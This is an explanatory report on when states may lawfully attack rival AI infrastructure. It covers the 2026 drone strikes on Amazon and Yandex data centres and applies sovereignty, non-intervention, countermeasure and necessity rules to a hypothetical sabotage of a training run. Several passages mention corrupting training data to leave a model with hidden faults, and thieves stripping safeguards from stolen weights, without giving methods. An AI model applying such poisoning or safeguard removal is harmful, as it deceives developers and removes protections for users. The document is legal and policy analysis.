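# When a state may attack another state's AI infrastructure: law, escalation and precedent

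## AI infrastructure as a target, and the law that applies

AI infrastructure is the data centres, chips, networks and stored models that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. Armed forces rely on some of it, sometimes in the same buildings that serve banks and food-delivery apps. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Some American strategists also expect states to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI project before it is finished. No treaty deals specifically with either situation, so lawyers apply general rules on force, sovereignty and warfare, most of which are older than the internet.

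Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Governments have begun to treat weights as security assets. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) recounts that the Biden administration created the first export control on advanced weights, which Washington rescinded in May 2025. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not yet exist, but most talk of sabotage stems from the fear that a rival will build it first.

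### Training clusters, model hosting and content pipelines

A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that a developer uses to create or improve a model. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the largest AI data center it tracks can draw about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

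Developers can often limit the delay from an interruption because they save partly trained weights as they go and can resume from the last copy. Older models can also be retrained quickly. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft site could do 23 runs of that size in a month, or roughly one every 31 hours. Frontier runs have grown along with the clusters, so a developer could not repeat a current run that quickly. If an attack physically destroys the site, the developer also loses the chips and the building. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which is fast for construction but a long delay in AI development.

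Model hosting means running a finished model on servers so that people or other systems can use it. An attack on hosting interrupts a service. After the Gulf strikes, people in the United Arab Emirates could not reach banking and delivery apps that depended on Amazon's cloud, and the data centres were still not working normally eleven days later, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security. A company with copies of its model and data in another region can restore the service from there. UNIDIR points out that this other region may be in a neutral country, which complicates a state's attempt to deny its enemy computing power.

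The same data centre can handle both training and hosting. Epoch AI cautions that a whole data centre does not necessarily serve one training run, since operators can run many workloads side by side or divide a site among customers. An attack meant to stop a training run or disable a military chatbot may therefore also shut down an unrelated payments system or ruin unrelated research.

A content pipeline is an organised system for producing and spreading material with AI, such as a state propaganda operation. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), negotiated in a process open to all member states, governments voiced concern about covert online campaigns to influence other states and noted that generative models have lowered the barriers to malicious activity, including deepfakes. Disrupting a pipeline stops its posts and videos, but its operators can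 usually start again elsewhere. A pipeline consists mostly of people, accounts and instructions, and it can run on a model trained and hosted by others, so the operators need no cluster of their own.

Destroying the computers that host a model does not eliminate copies held elsewhere. Once weights leave the developer's control, as Kurosaki stresses, nobody can get them back, and a thief can strip out the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments regulate open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, likewise treats their release as irreversible. Sabotage can therefore delay a model if it comes before training ends, but once the weights have spread, it can only reduce the number of chips available to run them. That may still matter, because a frontier model cannot do anything without chips to run it.

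### State A, State B and the range of possible acts

Suppose a company in State A begins the largest AI training run to date, in a data centre that also hosts services for A's banks. State B is A's rival, but the two are at peace. B's intelligence service believes the run might produce superintelligence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two reasons why a state in B's position would be alarmed. A might lose control of the system, which would endanger every state, including A itself. Or A might keep control and use the system to gain what the paper calls a strategic monopoly on power, for instance by finding B's nuclear submarines or blocking its missiles. The paper predicts that rivals will respond by threatening sabotage, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Both fears depend on a forecast of what the run will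 produce, which could equally be a somewhat better coding assistant.

B's options differ first in their effect. B can spy by watching the project or copying the weights, which leaves everything in State A working. Temporary disruption stops the work for hours or weeks. Lasting damage does not require breaking hardware, because corrupted training data can leave a model with hidden faults that show up months later, if at all. B can also physically destroy chips, power equipment or the building, which may kill the people inside.

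For most legal purposes, the effect of an attack matters more than whether the means are cyber or physical. A cyber operation can do more damage than a physical one. Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, whereas physically cutting a cable may cause no more than an outage.

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, have analyzed a case very close to this one, with the United States as State B and China as State A. Their summary in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* deals with sabotage of the data China uses to train its AI. They conclude that carefully designed cyber operations could slow China down without breaking international law. Other lawyers would dispute some steps in their reasoning, so the legal questions need to be taken in order.

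### The order of legal questions

1. Is there an armed conflict between the two states?
2. If not, does the act violate sovereignty, intervene in the other state's affairs, or amount to force?
3. If it does any of these, does the law excuse it?
4. If there is an armed conflict, is the target lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable?

An armed conflict between states begins when one engages in hostilities with another, whatever either government calls it. A and B are at peace, so B starts at the second question, but firing a missile at A would itself create an armed conflict between them. Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain did so with those countries, according to Just Security's analysis. B would then have to answer for its decision to use force and, separately, for its choice of target.

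Sovereignty and non-intervention are the rules that matter for most hostile acts in peacetime. Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the servers on it. The ban on intervention is narrower and forbids one state from coercing another in matters that international law leaves to the other's own choice. On Corn and Jensen's reading, corrupting A's training data would count as coercion if B intended to dictate A's actions or deprive A of a protected prerogative. States disagree sharply about how much sovereignty adds to the ban on intervention. The African Union, speaking for 55 states, regards any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace. If the African Union is right, B breaks the law as soon as it enters A's network without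 authorisation, and most of the sabotage by hacking that Corn and Jensen consider lawful would be unlawful.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In the prevailing view, "force" means armed force, and a cyber operation qualifies when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. The test for cyber operations comes from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding expert restatement of the law. *Use of force*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, presents the test alongside governments' positions. Bombing an AI cluster is plainly a use of force, but Corn and Jensen think that poisoning data probably is not.

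Three things can make force lawful: the consent of the state where it happens, authorisation by the UN Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack. In its Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, although the United States, as CCDCOE's *Self defence* records, claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful force. On the Court's view, B could use force unlawfully against A without giving A a right to respond with force. Lesser wrongs are even further from justifying a military response, a point The National (2026) makes about data theft and election interference. As for B's own claim to self-defence, Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that AI development could amount to an imminent armed attack. The Security Council can act earlier, against a threat to the peace, but each of its five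 permanent members has a veto, so B could not expect authorisation if A is one of them.

The law of state responsibility can excuse otherwise unlawful acts short of force. A countermeasure is such an act, taken to make another state stop its own unlawful act. Training a large model is not unlawful, so it cannot justify a countermeasure, though stealing the data for it might. B's other possible plea is necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril and which states and courts construe narrowly. B needs no excuse for retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats.

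The law of armed conflict governs how states fight once a conflict exists, and it binds both aggressor and victim. It divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives, which contribute effectively to military action and whose loss gives the attacker a definite military advantage. There is no middle category for a data centre that serves both an army and a bank. Intended future use can be enough to make a site a military objective, as Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu argue in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). But an attacker cannot justify a strike solely because the enemy once trained a military model there. Even against a lawful target, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. How these rules apply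 to hacking is unsettled, because states disagree on whether an operation that breaks nothing is an "attack" and whether data is a protected object. Biggio and Kastelic examine both disputes in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (2026).

### Binding rules and voluntary norms

The four questions above all concern binding law. UN member states have also repeatedly endorsed eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, which people often cite as if they were law. Under the most relevant norm, states should not use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure or impair its use in serving the public. The norm covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". An otherwise lawful operation does not breach it, so State A could not use the norm to fill a gap in the law. Each state also decides for itself which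 infrastructure is critical, but State A would not change State B's legal obligations by designating its own clusters as critical.

In the 2025 report, United Nations members confirmed that the norms neither replace nor alter binding obligations. They also named data centres and cloud services among the systems increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity. They did not settle when a cyber operation becomes force. The National reports that negotiators removed a sentence on that point after objections. A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has inherited the norms, and Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* dates its first working session to July 2026. More than 100 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. These statements are probably more promising than the UN negotiations, since they can help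 to form customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it.

### Lawful, legitimate and wise

An act is lawful if it breaks no binding rule or if the law excuses it. It is legitimate if B can justify it to people outside B, including the people it harms. That would normally require a grave danger, solid evidence, gentler remedies that have failed, and some restraint in the harm done. It is wise if B ends up safer.

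An act can pass one of these tests and fail another. Corn and Jensen find that international law leaves certain kinds of sabotage open to the United States, but add that they do not advocate them. That distinction is sensible, because B might corrupt A's data without crossing a legal line, and A might discover it, restart from a clean copy and do the same to B. A harder case is a strike that seems justified but has a weak legal basis. If B had excellent evidence that A was about to lose control of a dangerous system, A refused to talk, and the Security Council was deadlocked, many people might accept a limited strike on the cluster. It would still be very hard to fit within Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

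Leaders have faced similar choices before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The people who weighed those plans knew what an atomic bomb could do, whereas State B would be guessing what a training run will produce, and the company running it may not know either.

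## Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armed forces attacked data centres before 2026, but the best-known targets belonged to governments. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a survey by CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, reports that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a centre affiliated with the Russian military in 2024, according to a 2026 analysis from Georgia Tech. In 2026 the attacks became more frequent and spread to private companies' data centres. CEOBS cites a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October.

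### The Gulf and Iran

Before dawn on 1 March, early in the American and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The attack also damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, although according to the Georgia Tech analysis it is less clear that Iran meant to hit that one. Amazon told its customers that the drones had damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had done further damage, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October. Banks in the Emirates were among the businesses that lost service.

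Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Ten days after the attack, an Iranian news agency extended the argument to the region's big technology companies, calling their data centres and other property "enemy technology infrastructure".

The general claim has some basis. The American military used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence analysis and operational support during the war, and the computing for this work usually runs on Amazon's cloud. But it runs on a secure part of that cloud reserved for secret government data. American rules also require providers to keep military data inside the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission, and the lawyers at Just Security knew of no such permission for the Gulf sites.

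The Georgia Tech analysis offers other explanations. Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties to Washington or to alarm investors. It may also have hit the data centres because they were easy targets, being large and fragile with no air defences of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain. Of those that got through, four struck data centres and others struck airports and hotels. That pattern looks more like a broad bombardment than a campaign against military computing, though it does not rule out a military motive for the Amazon strikes.

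On 31 March Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies. The list included the chip companies Nvidia and Intel, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, the equipment makers Apple, Dell, HP and Cisco, the defence software company Palantir, and Meta. A drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, according to the Financial Times. On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The evidence for this attack is weaker than for the Amazon strikes because it comes only from the attacker, while Amazon itself confirmed the strikes.

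The lasting damage became clear only in September, when Amazon said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held exclusively in one of its three Emirati availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centres that Amazon runs separately, so that a failure in one zone leaves the others working. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes in Bahrain damaged several zones and in effect took the whole region offline. Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach, but those whose only copy was in a zone that Amazon could not restore lost their data permanently.

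On 11 March a missile also hit an Iranian data centre, run by the state-owned Bank Sepah in Tehran, according to a Jerusalem Post report cited in the Georgia Tech analysis. American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the centre held salary data.

CSIS called that first month's strikes a sea change in warfare, while the Georgia Tech researcher saw no significant change in the nature of war. The researcher did expect commercial data centres to be targeted again, and they were within six months.

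In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting in the Gulf, which had halted, resumed.

### Ukraine and Russia

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres in September. The attacks damaged at least six, including sites run by MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina, and also hit the telecoms companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Ukrainian officials said that a strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. The attacks also disrupted television broadcasts. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the data centres had to shut down completely.

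Two days later Russia attacked Kyiv's Solomianskyi district, killing at least three people and injuring seven, one of them a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). It is unclear how many of the victims were in or near a data centre.

Moscow claimed that Ukraine's armed forces were using the data centres, and in one case specified military intelligence (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). President Volodymyr Zelensky replied that "ordinary life is simply a target". Both statements could be partly true of a commercial host with many customers, and neither government has an interest in describing them all.

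Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes that hit three of Yandex's six data centres over four days. Yandex roughly combines the roles of Google, Uber and Amazon in Russia. Within a week, Ukraine also struck Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and VKontakte, the country's main social network.

The target of the first strike, at Sasovo, was initially unclear because the data centre there shares premises with a machine-tool plant and Ukraine's military did not at first comment. Britain has sanctioned the plant since 2024 over its links to the Russian arms industry. The next day the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point announced that its drones had struck Yandex's Kaluga site and disabled several modules, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Zelensky then acknowledged the campaign. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters,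 according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). He added that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still doing so. His stated reason was retaliation, whereas Moscow and Tehran had alleged military use, and this difference matters in judging whether a site was a lawful target.

The dates of the last two strikes come from Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

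| Date | Place | Operator | What the site held | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 7–8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Two of the company's three AI supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | The company's largest data centre, designed for 63 megawatts | Partial shutdown |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | The third AI supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
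| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | A data centre and AI hub, still under construction according to the Council on Foreign Relations | Extent not disclosed |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Servers for the social network | Extent not disclosed |

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking can draw. But the sites that Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

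Ordinary Russians immediately had trouble with email, card payments, food orders and Yandex's voice assistant, and taxi drivers waited for passengers they could not contact. The failures also affected other businesses that rented Yandex's servers, including retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian segment of TikTok. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company has not disclosed how many the strikes affected.

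Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one data centre, but it lost three. It arranged for competing cloud companies to take some of its customers and, on 10 October, changed its terms of service to exclude liability for drone strikes. Recovery was harder because Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine, by contrast, had placed critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage from Russia's strikes. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the attacks might push Russian companies to rent computing in Europe, contrary to government policy.

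By November most services were running again. Yandex announced on 10 November that it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud and that the other 2.84% was permanently lost. The lost data could amount to around 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). As in the Gulf, customers with backups fared better, and those who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Experts cited by the business daily Kommersant estimated that replacing the equipment would take about six months, while others spoke of years. Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

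NBC's count of 27 is too low because it ends the day before the VKontakte strike, and CEOBS confirms that more attacks had followed by late October. The November reports by Meduza and The Moscow Times cover repairs and data loss from the October strikes and mention no new strikes.

### Suspected acts outside open war

Iran, Russia and Ukraine were all at war when they struck, and most of the attackers openly acknowledged their attacks. Two other incidents took place away from any battlefield, and the attacker's identity in both is much less certain.

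The first was an attempted arson at a data centre in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, reported on 18 October. Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia, according to the public broadcaster LRT, but the suspects were still at large in the days that followed. European governments have also blamed Russia and its proxies for other suspected sabotage, including damage to undersea cables, but nobody has publicly proved that Russia commissioned this attempt. The company stored equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and CEOBS considers that equipment a more likely target than data.

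In the second incident, hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, according to a Reuters report of 27 November that cited unnamed sources. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) places the breach within a series of intrusions at Western military and intelligence agencies. The Reuters report is recent and does not establish that a state was responsible. It is also unclear whether the hackers disrupted anything, and if they only copied files, the incident was espionage.

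### AI computing at the damaged sites

Most of the sites were ordinary commercial data centres. The Amazon sites in the Gulf hosted banks and consumer services. Cloud customers can run AI models on such servers, but the reported harm was to general computing. The Ukrainian sites belonged mainly to hosting and telecoms companies, and another data centre served Bank Sepah.

Two of the Yandex sites, Sasovo and Vladimir, are the clear exceptions. Sasovo housed the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, and Vladimir housed Galushkin. Yandex uses all three to train the language models behind its products, which makes these the best-documented strikes on buildings that contained training clusters. Both buildings also hosted everyday cloud services.

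The strikes may have damaged the supercomputers themselves, but this is unconfirmed. Satellite images showed serious damage to the data centres, and Klimarev and other observers inferred that fire and soot had probably ruined many of the chips. Yandex at first declined to comment. On 26 October it announced that all three machines had survived and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

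Yandex's statement came later than the outsiders' guesses and is more specific. The company also had direct access to the machines, which they lacked. But it has an interest in reassuring investors and in denying Ukraine a success. A photograph of a burnt roof cannot settle the matter because it does not show the racks inside. A better test will be whether Yandex resumes training at its pre-October scale.

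Even by the company's own account, the attacks disrupted its AI work, since it was still installing the machines at their new locations in late October. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that the three machines operate independently rather than as a single cluster. Yandex could therefore house them in different places, and the loss of one need not stop the other two.

If the chips did burn, Yandex will struggle to replace them. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, an American design from 2020. These are far from the newest chips, but sanctions and a worldwide shortage of advanced chips make them hard for Russia to buy. Klimarev doubted that Yandex could complete the repairs in a year, "or even at all".

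The Sberbank site is harder to classify. The Associated Press described it as a data centre and AI hub, but Martin writes that it was still under construction. If so, Ukraine may have delayed future computing power without stopping any existing AI work. Neither account establishes whether Sberbank had already installed AI chips there.

None of the sites known to have been hit was a leading site for training frontier AI. Yandex's most powerful supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021, and a Kremlin-aligned university has estimated that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Klimarev believes that the strikes set Russia far back in the AI race. Martin agrees that they will slow Russian AI, but expects them to have minimal effect on the global competition. The effect on global competition is the more useful measure of whether a state has yet attacked frontier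 AI. Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced Russian bot activity on social media, though others soon disputed this.

The closest thing to a frontier AI target is Stargate UAE, a data centre complex that American technology companies are helping to build in the Emirates. Iran has explicitly threatened it, but there is no public report of a strike on it. In September Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Emirates were revising the original plan for a ten-square-mile campus. The threat and the attacks on other sites may have been enough to prompt the change.

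## Peacetime interference: sovereignty, intervention and countermeasures

The drone strikes on Amazon's and Yandex's data centres were plainly uses of force by governments at war. State B, which is at peace with State A, would more likely attack over the network. Its hackers might insert bad data into the training run, so that A's company spends months making a model that fails in ways nobody can explain. Even without physical damage or injury, the operation may still violate A's sovereignty or the ban on intervention, but governments disagree about how far each of these rules goes.

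### Sovereignty as a rule and as a principle

France takes one of the strictest positions. In a 2019 text reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, its defence ministry treats any cyberattack by a state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* called the text the most significant that any state had issued on the subject. France also defines cyberattack broadly. According to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), the term covers any operation that breaches the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Reading a secret file breaches confidentiality, altering it breaches integrity, and locking out its owner breaches availability. Poisoning training data is a clear breach of integrity. On the French view, B breaks the law when it alters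 the data, even if the finished model works properly. France considers the gravity of the breach when deciding how to respond.

The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that any prohibition on states needs a clear basis in a treaty or in customary law. It finds no such basis for a general sovereignty rule that goes beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, B's sabotage breaks no general rule if it is neither coercive nor forcible, even if A's company loses a year's work.

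The United States takes a position between them, set out in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), which collects the views of fifteen governments. The US government holds that remote operations on computers in another country are not unlawful in themselves, most clearly when they have little or no effect there. It accepts that some operations could break international law without amounting to intervention, but does not say which ones. A ruined training run is more than a minimal effect, so B could not rely on the American position with much confidence.

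Few other states join Britain in rejecting outright the view that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. ESIL, the European Society of International Law, calls Britain the "arch sceptic" and notes that most states with a published position apply the principle of sovereignty to cyberspace. An older count by CCDCOE listed Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran and the Netherlands as treating sovereignty as a binding rule. Only Britain was listed as opposed, with support from the Pentagon's general counsel. The African Union's position has since added to the weight of opinion against Britain.

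But the count doesn't show which states have the big AI projects. Lahmann's *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* places the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in one camp and China, Russia and Iran in another, and finds that both camps disagree with the legal view that prevails elsewhere. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are therefore outside the emerging consensus, for opposite reasons.

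States that accept sovereignty as a rule still have to decide what breaches it. The experts behind the Tallinn Manual accepted the rule unanimously, but *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* points out that most of them saw no violation in merely installing malicious code in a foreign system and keeping it there, because they looked for effects. The chapter objects that sovereignty has traditionally included the right to decide who may enter a territory and act there, so unauthorised presence should be enough to violate it.

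On the effects-based approach, B's hackers could remain inside A's cluster for months without violating A's sovereignty. Corrupting the data is harder to defend, because a training cluster exists to produce usable models and loses that function for as long as the corruption goes unnoticed. B could still argue that the chips work and that it spoiled only an unfinished model. If B made the model only slightly worse, even lawyers who accept that sovereignty is a binding rule could reasonably disagree about whether B had broken it.

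### Intervention and the problem of secret coercion

The ban on intervention is better established, since Britain, France and the United States all accept it. Its standard definition comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. An intervention is unlawful if it bears on matters that the other state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

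A's freedom to decide is fairly easy to establish if the training run belongs to a national programme. No treaty limits the development of AI, so funding it is an ordinary choice of economic or defence policy. It is less clear that a private company's decision to train a particular model counts as A's decision. A's complaint is stronger the more its government pays for the run, directs it or depends on it. In the United Nations compendium, Estonia lists military, security and critical infrastructure systems among the targets of operations that could count as intervention.

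Coercion is harder to establish when the sabotage is covert, because A does not know that anyone is putting pressure on it. Estonia defines coercion as making a state take a course of action that it would not voluntarily seek. B would coerce A in this sense if it threatened to ruin A's training run unless A cancelled it. A saboteur who hopes to go unnoticed is not trying to get a decision from A, and A's government continues with its policy but gets a bad model.

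Australia's definition is wider. It covers any means that take away, or are intended to take away, a government's power over inherently sovereign matters. A government can lose that power without knowing it, so secret sabotage could qualify. Corn and Jensen's test for coercion covers both definitions.

The United States offers the closest official example to a spoiled training run. It suggests that an operation could be unlawful intervention if it coercively interferes with a state's ability to protect its people's health, for instance by disrupting vaccine research during a pandemic. An attack on a vaccine laboratory can stop research without changing anyone's policy, so the example is easier to explain under Australia's definition than Estonia's. The analogy with AI is limited because protecting public health is a core duty of government, unlike building a better chatbot.

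The wider definition is better. If only open pressure counted, a state could escape the rule by hiding what it did. Britain has a particular reason to prefer the wider definition, because it recognises no separate rule on sovereignty and so must rely mainly on non-intervention below the level of force. Its own examples fit that definition. Operations to undermine the stability of another state's financial system or to target its essential medical services do not require the victim government to change its mind. B's legal position would be especially weak if its sabotage spread from the training run to the banks that share the building.

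France says that digital interference that may harm its political, economic, social or cultural system may violate the principle of non-intervention. Its position barely depends on the debate over coercion, which that passage does not mention.

### Spying and the critical infrastructure norm

B might steal the model weights instead of sabotaging the training run. This could hurt A far more, since B would then have the model itself, but the legal case against B is weaker because no general rule of international law forbids spying as such. Nearly all states spy, and they have shown little interest in a treaty against it. Lawyers therefore look at how the spying was done. CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, for example, tests the hacking of government departments against sovereignty, non-intervention, and diplomatic and consular law.

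Copying weights leaves A's systems running and does not force A to do anything, so it is unlikely to count as intervention. Nor does it violate sovereignty under most effects-based tests. It is more likely to do so under France's definition, because theft breaches confidentiality. The victim can find it impossible to tell spying from sabotage, because the same access serves both purposes. An engineer in A who finds B's code in the cluster may not know whether B is reading the data or preparing to change it.

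The UN norm on critical infrastructure covers only conduct that already breaks international law, so it adds little law and its effect is mostly political. It is one of eleven norms that a UN expert group drew up in 2015 and the General Assembly endorsed the same year. Under the norm, a state should neither conduct nor knowingly support such an operation, so B would also breach it by equipping a hacker group to carry one out. The norm concerns infrastructure that serves the public. Payment systems fit that description much better than an unfinished model does, though A might argue that a hosted model fits too if hospitals or ministries rely on it. Australia describes the norms as reflecting the expectations of the international community, and a government that has endorsed them will find it embarrassing to explain why it ignored one.

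### When a prior wrong excuses a countermeasure

B may have an excuse for unlawful sabotage if A broke the law first. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, set out the conditions. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments such as Australia and Estonia accept that much of their content reflects customary law.

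| Condition for a countermeasure | What it requires | Problem for B if it spoils A's training run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior wrong | A has breached a legal duty that it owes to B | Training a model breaches no such duty |
| Attribution | The breach is legally the act of State A | A private company's conduct is not normally A's |
| Notice | B calls on A to comply, announces its decision and offers to negotiate, except that it may take urgent measures first | A warning would prompt A to check its data |
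| Proportionality | The response is commensurate with B's injury | A frontier run may be worth far more than whatever B lost |
| Reversibility | As far as possible, B can resume its normal obligations afterwards | Hidden faults may remain, and A cannot recover the lost time |
| No force | The response stays below the threshold of force | Destroying chips would probably cross it |

A countermeasure must also aim to make A comply, and B must suspend it once A's wrongful act has stopped. Secret sabotage fits these requirements badly, because A's government cannot yield to pressure it does not know about, and B cannot readily reverse a fault inside a model. An operation that locks A's hackers out of their own servers fits better, because it can stop the wrongful act directly and B can reverse it.

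Governments differ on whether a state must give notice before taking countermeasures. The United States says the injured state must generally first demand that the wrongful act stop, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights. France allows a similar exception. Britain goes further, saying notice may not be obligatory when the response depends on covert capabilities, since a warning could expose them. It still requires that acting without notice be necessary and proportionate to the aim of securing compliance.

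Attribution involves both law and evidence. Legally, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Control is difficult to show. In the Nicaragua case the Court required "effective control", and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and even planning an operation as a whole fell short of it. The United States adds that a state becomes responsible if it later acknowledges an operation and adopts it as its own.

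The United States holds that the injured state judges the facts for itself. It must act reasonably, but "absolute certainty is not required". Britain, France and the United States all deny any duty to publish the evidence, although the United States recommends releasing enough for others to check the accusation. The accuser bears the risk of error. If B blames A for something that State C did, B's response is not a countermeasure and is unlawful. A valid countermeasure against A also does not excuse a breach of C's rights, which matters when customers from many countries share a data centre.

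Suppose A's hackers attack a small ally of B that cannot hit back. France holds that B may not take countermeasures on the ally's behalf, because only the victim has that right. Estonia, a small country that borders a hostile Russia, says states may respond individually or collectively. The 2001 Articles left the point open. Estonia's view would make the law more useful to weak states, which may otherwise be unable to exercise their right. It would also let powerful states appoint themselves enforcers, and in a dispute over AI a coalition might claim to be punishing A for an injury that had affected almost no one. States can avoid the problem by acting together through retorsion, of which Estonia cites the European Union's cyber sanctions as an example.

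### Necessity without a prior wrong

B can plead necessity even if A has done nothing wrong, which makes it the more natural plea for a government that fears an accident. Under Article 25 of the 2001 Articles, B's act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of A or of the international community. B cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, and even if the plea succeeds, B may still have to pay for the damage.

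The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, and argued that the ecological danger left it no choice. The Court held that fear of a possible danger was not enough, but accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to occur.

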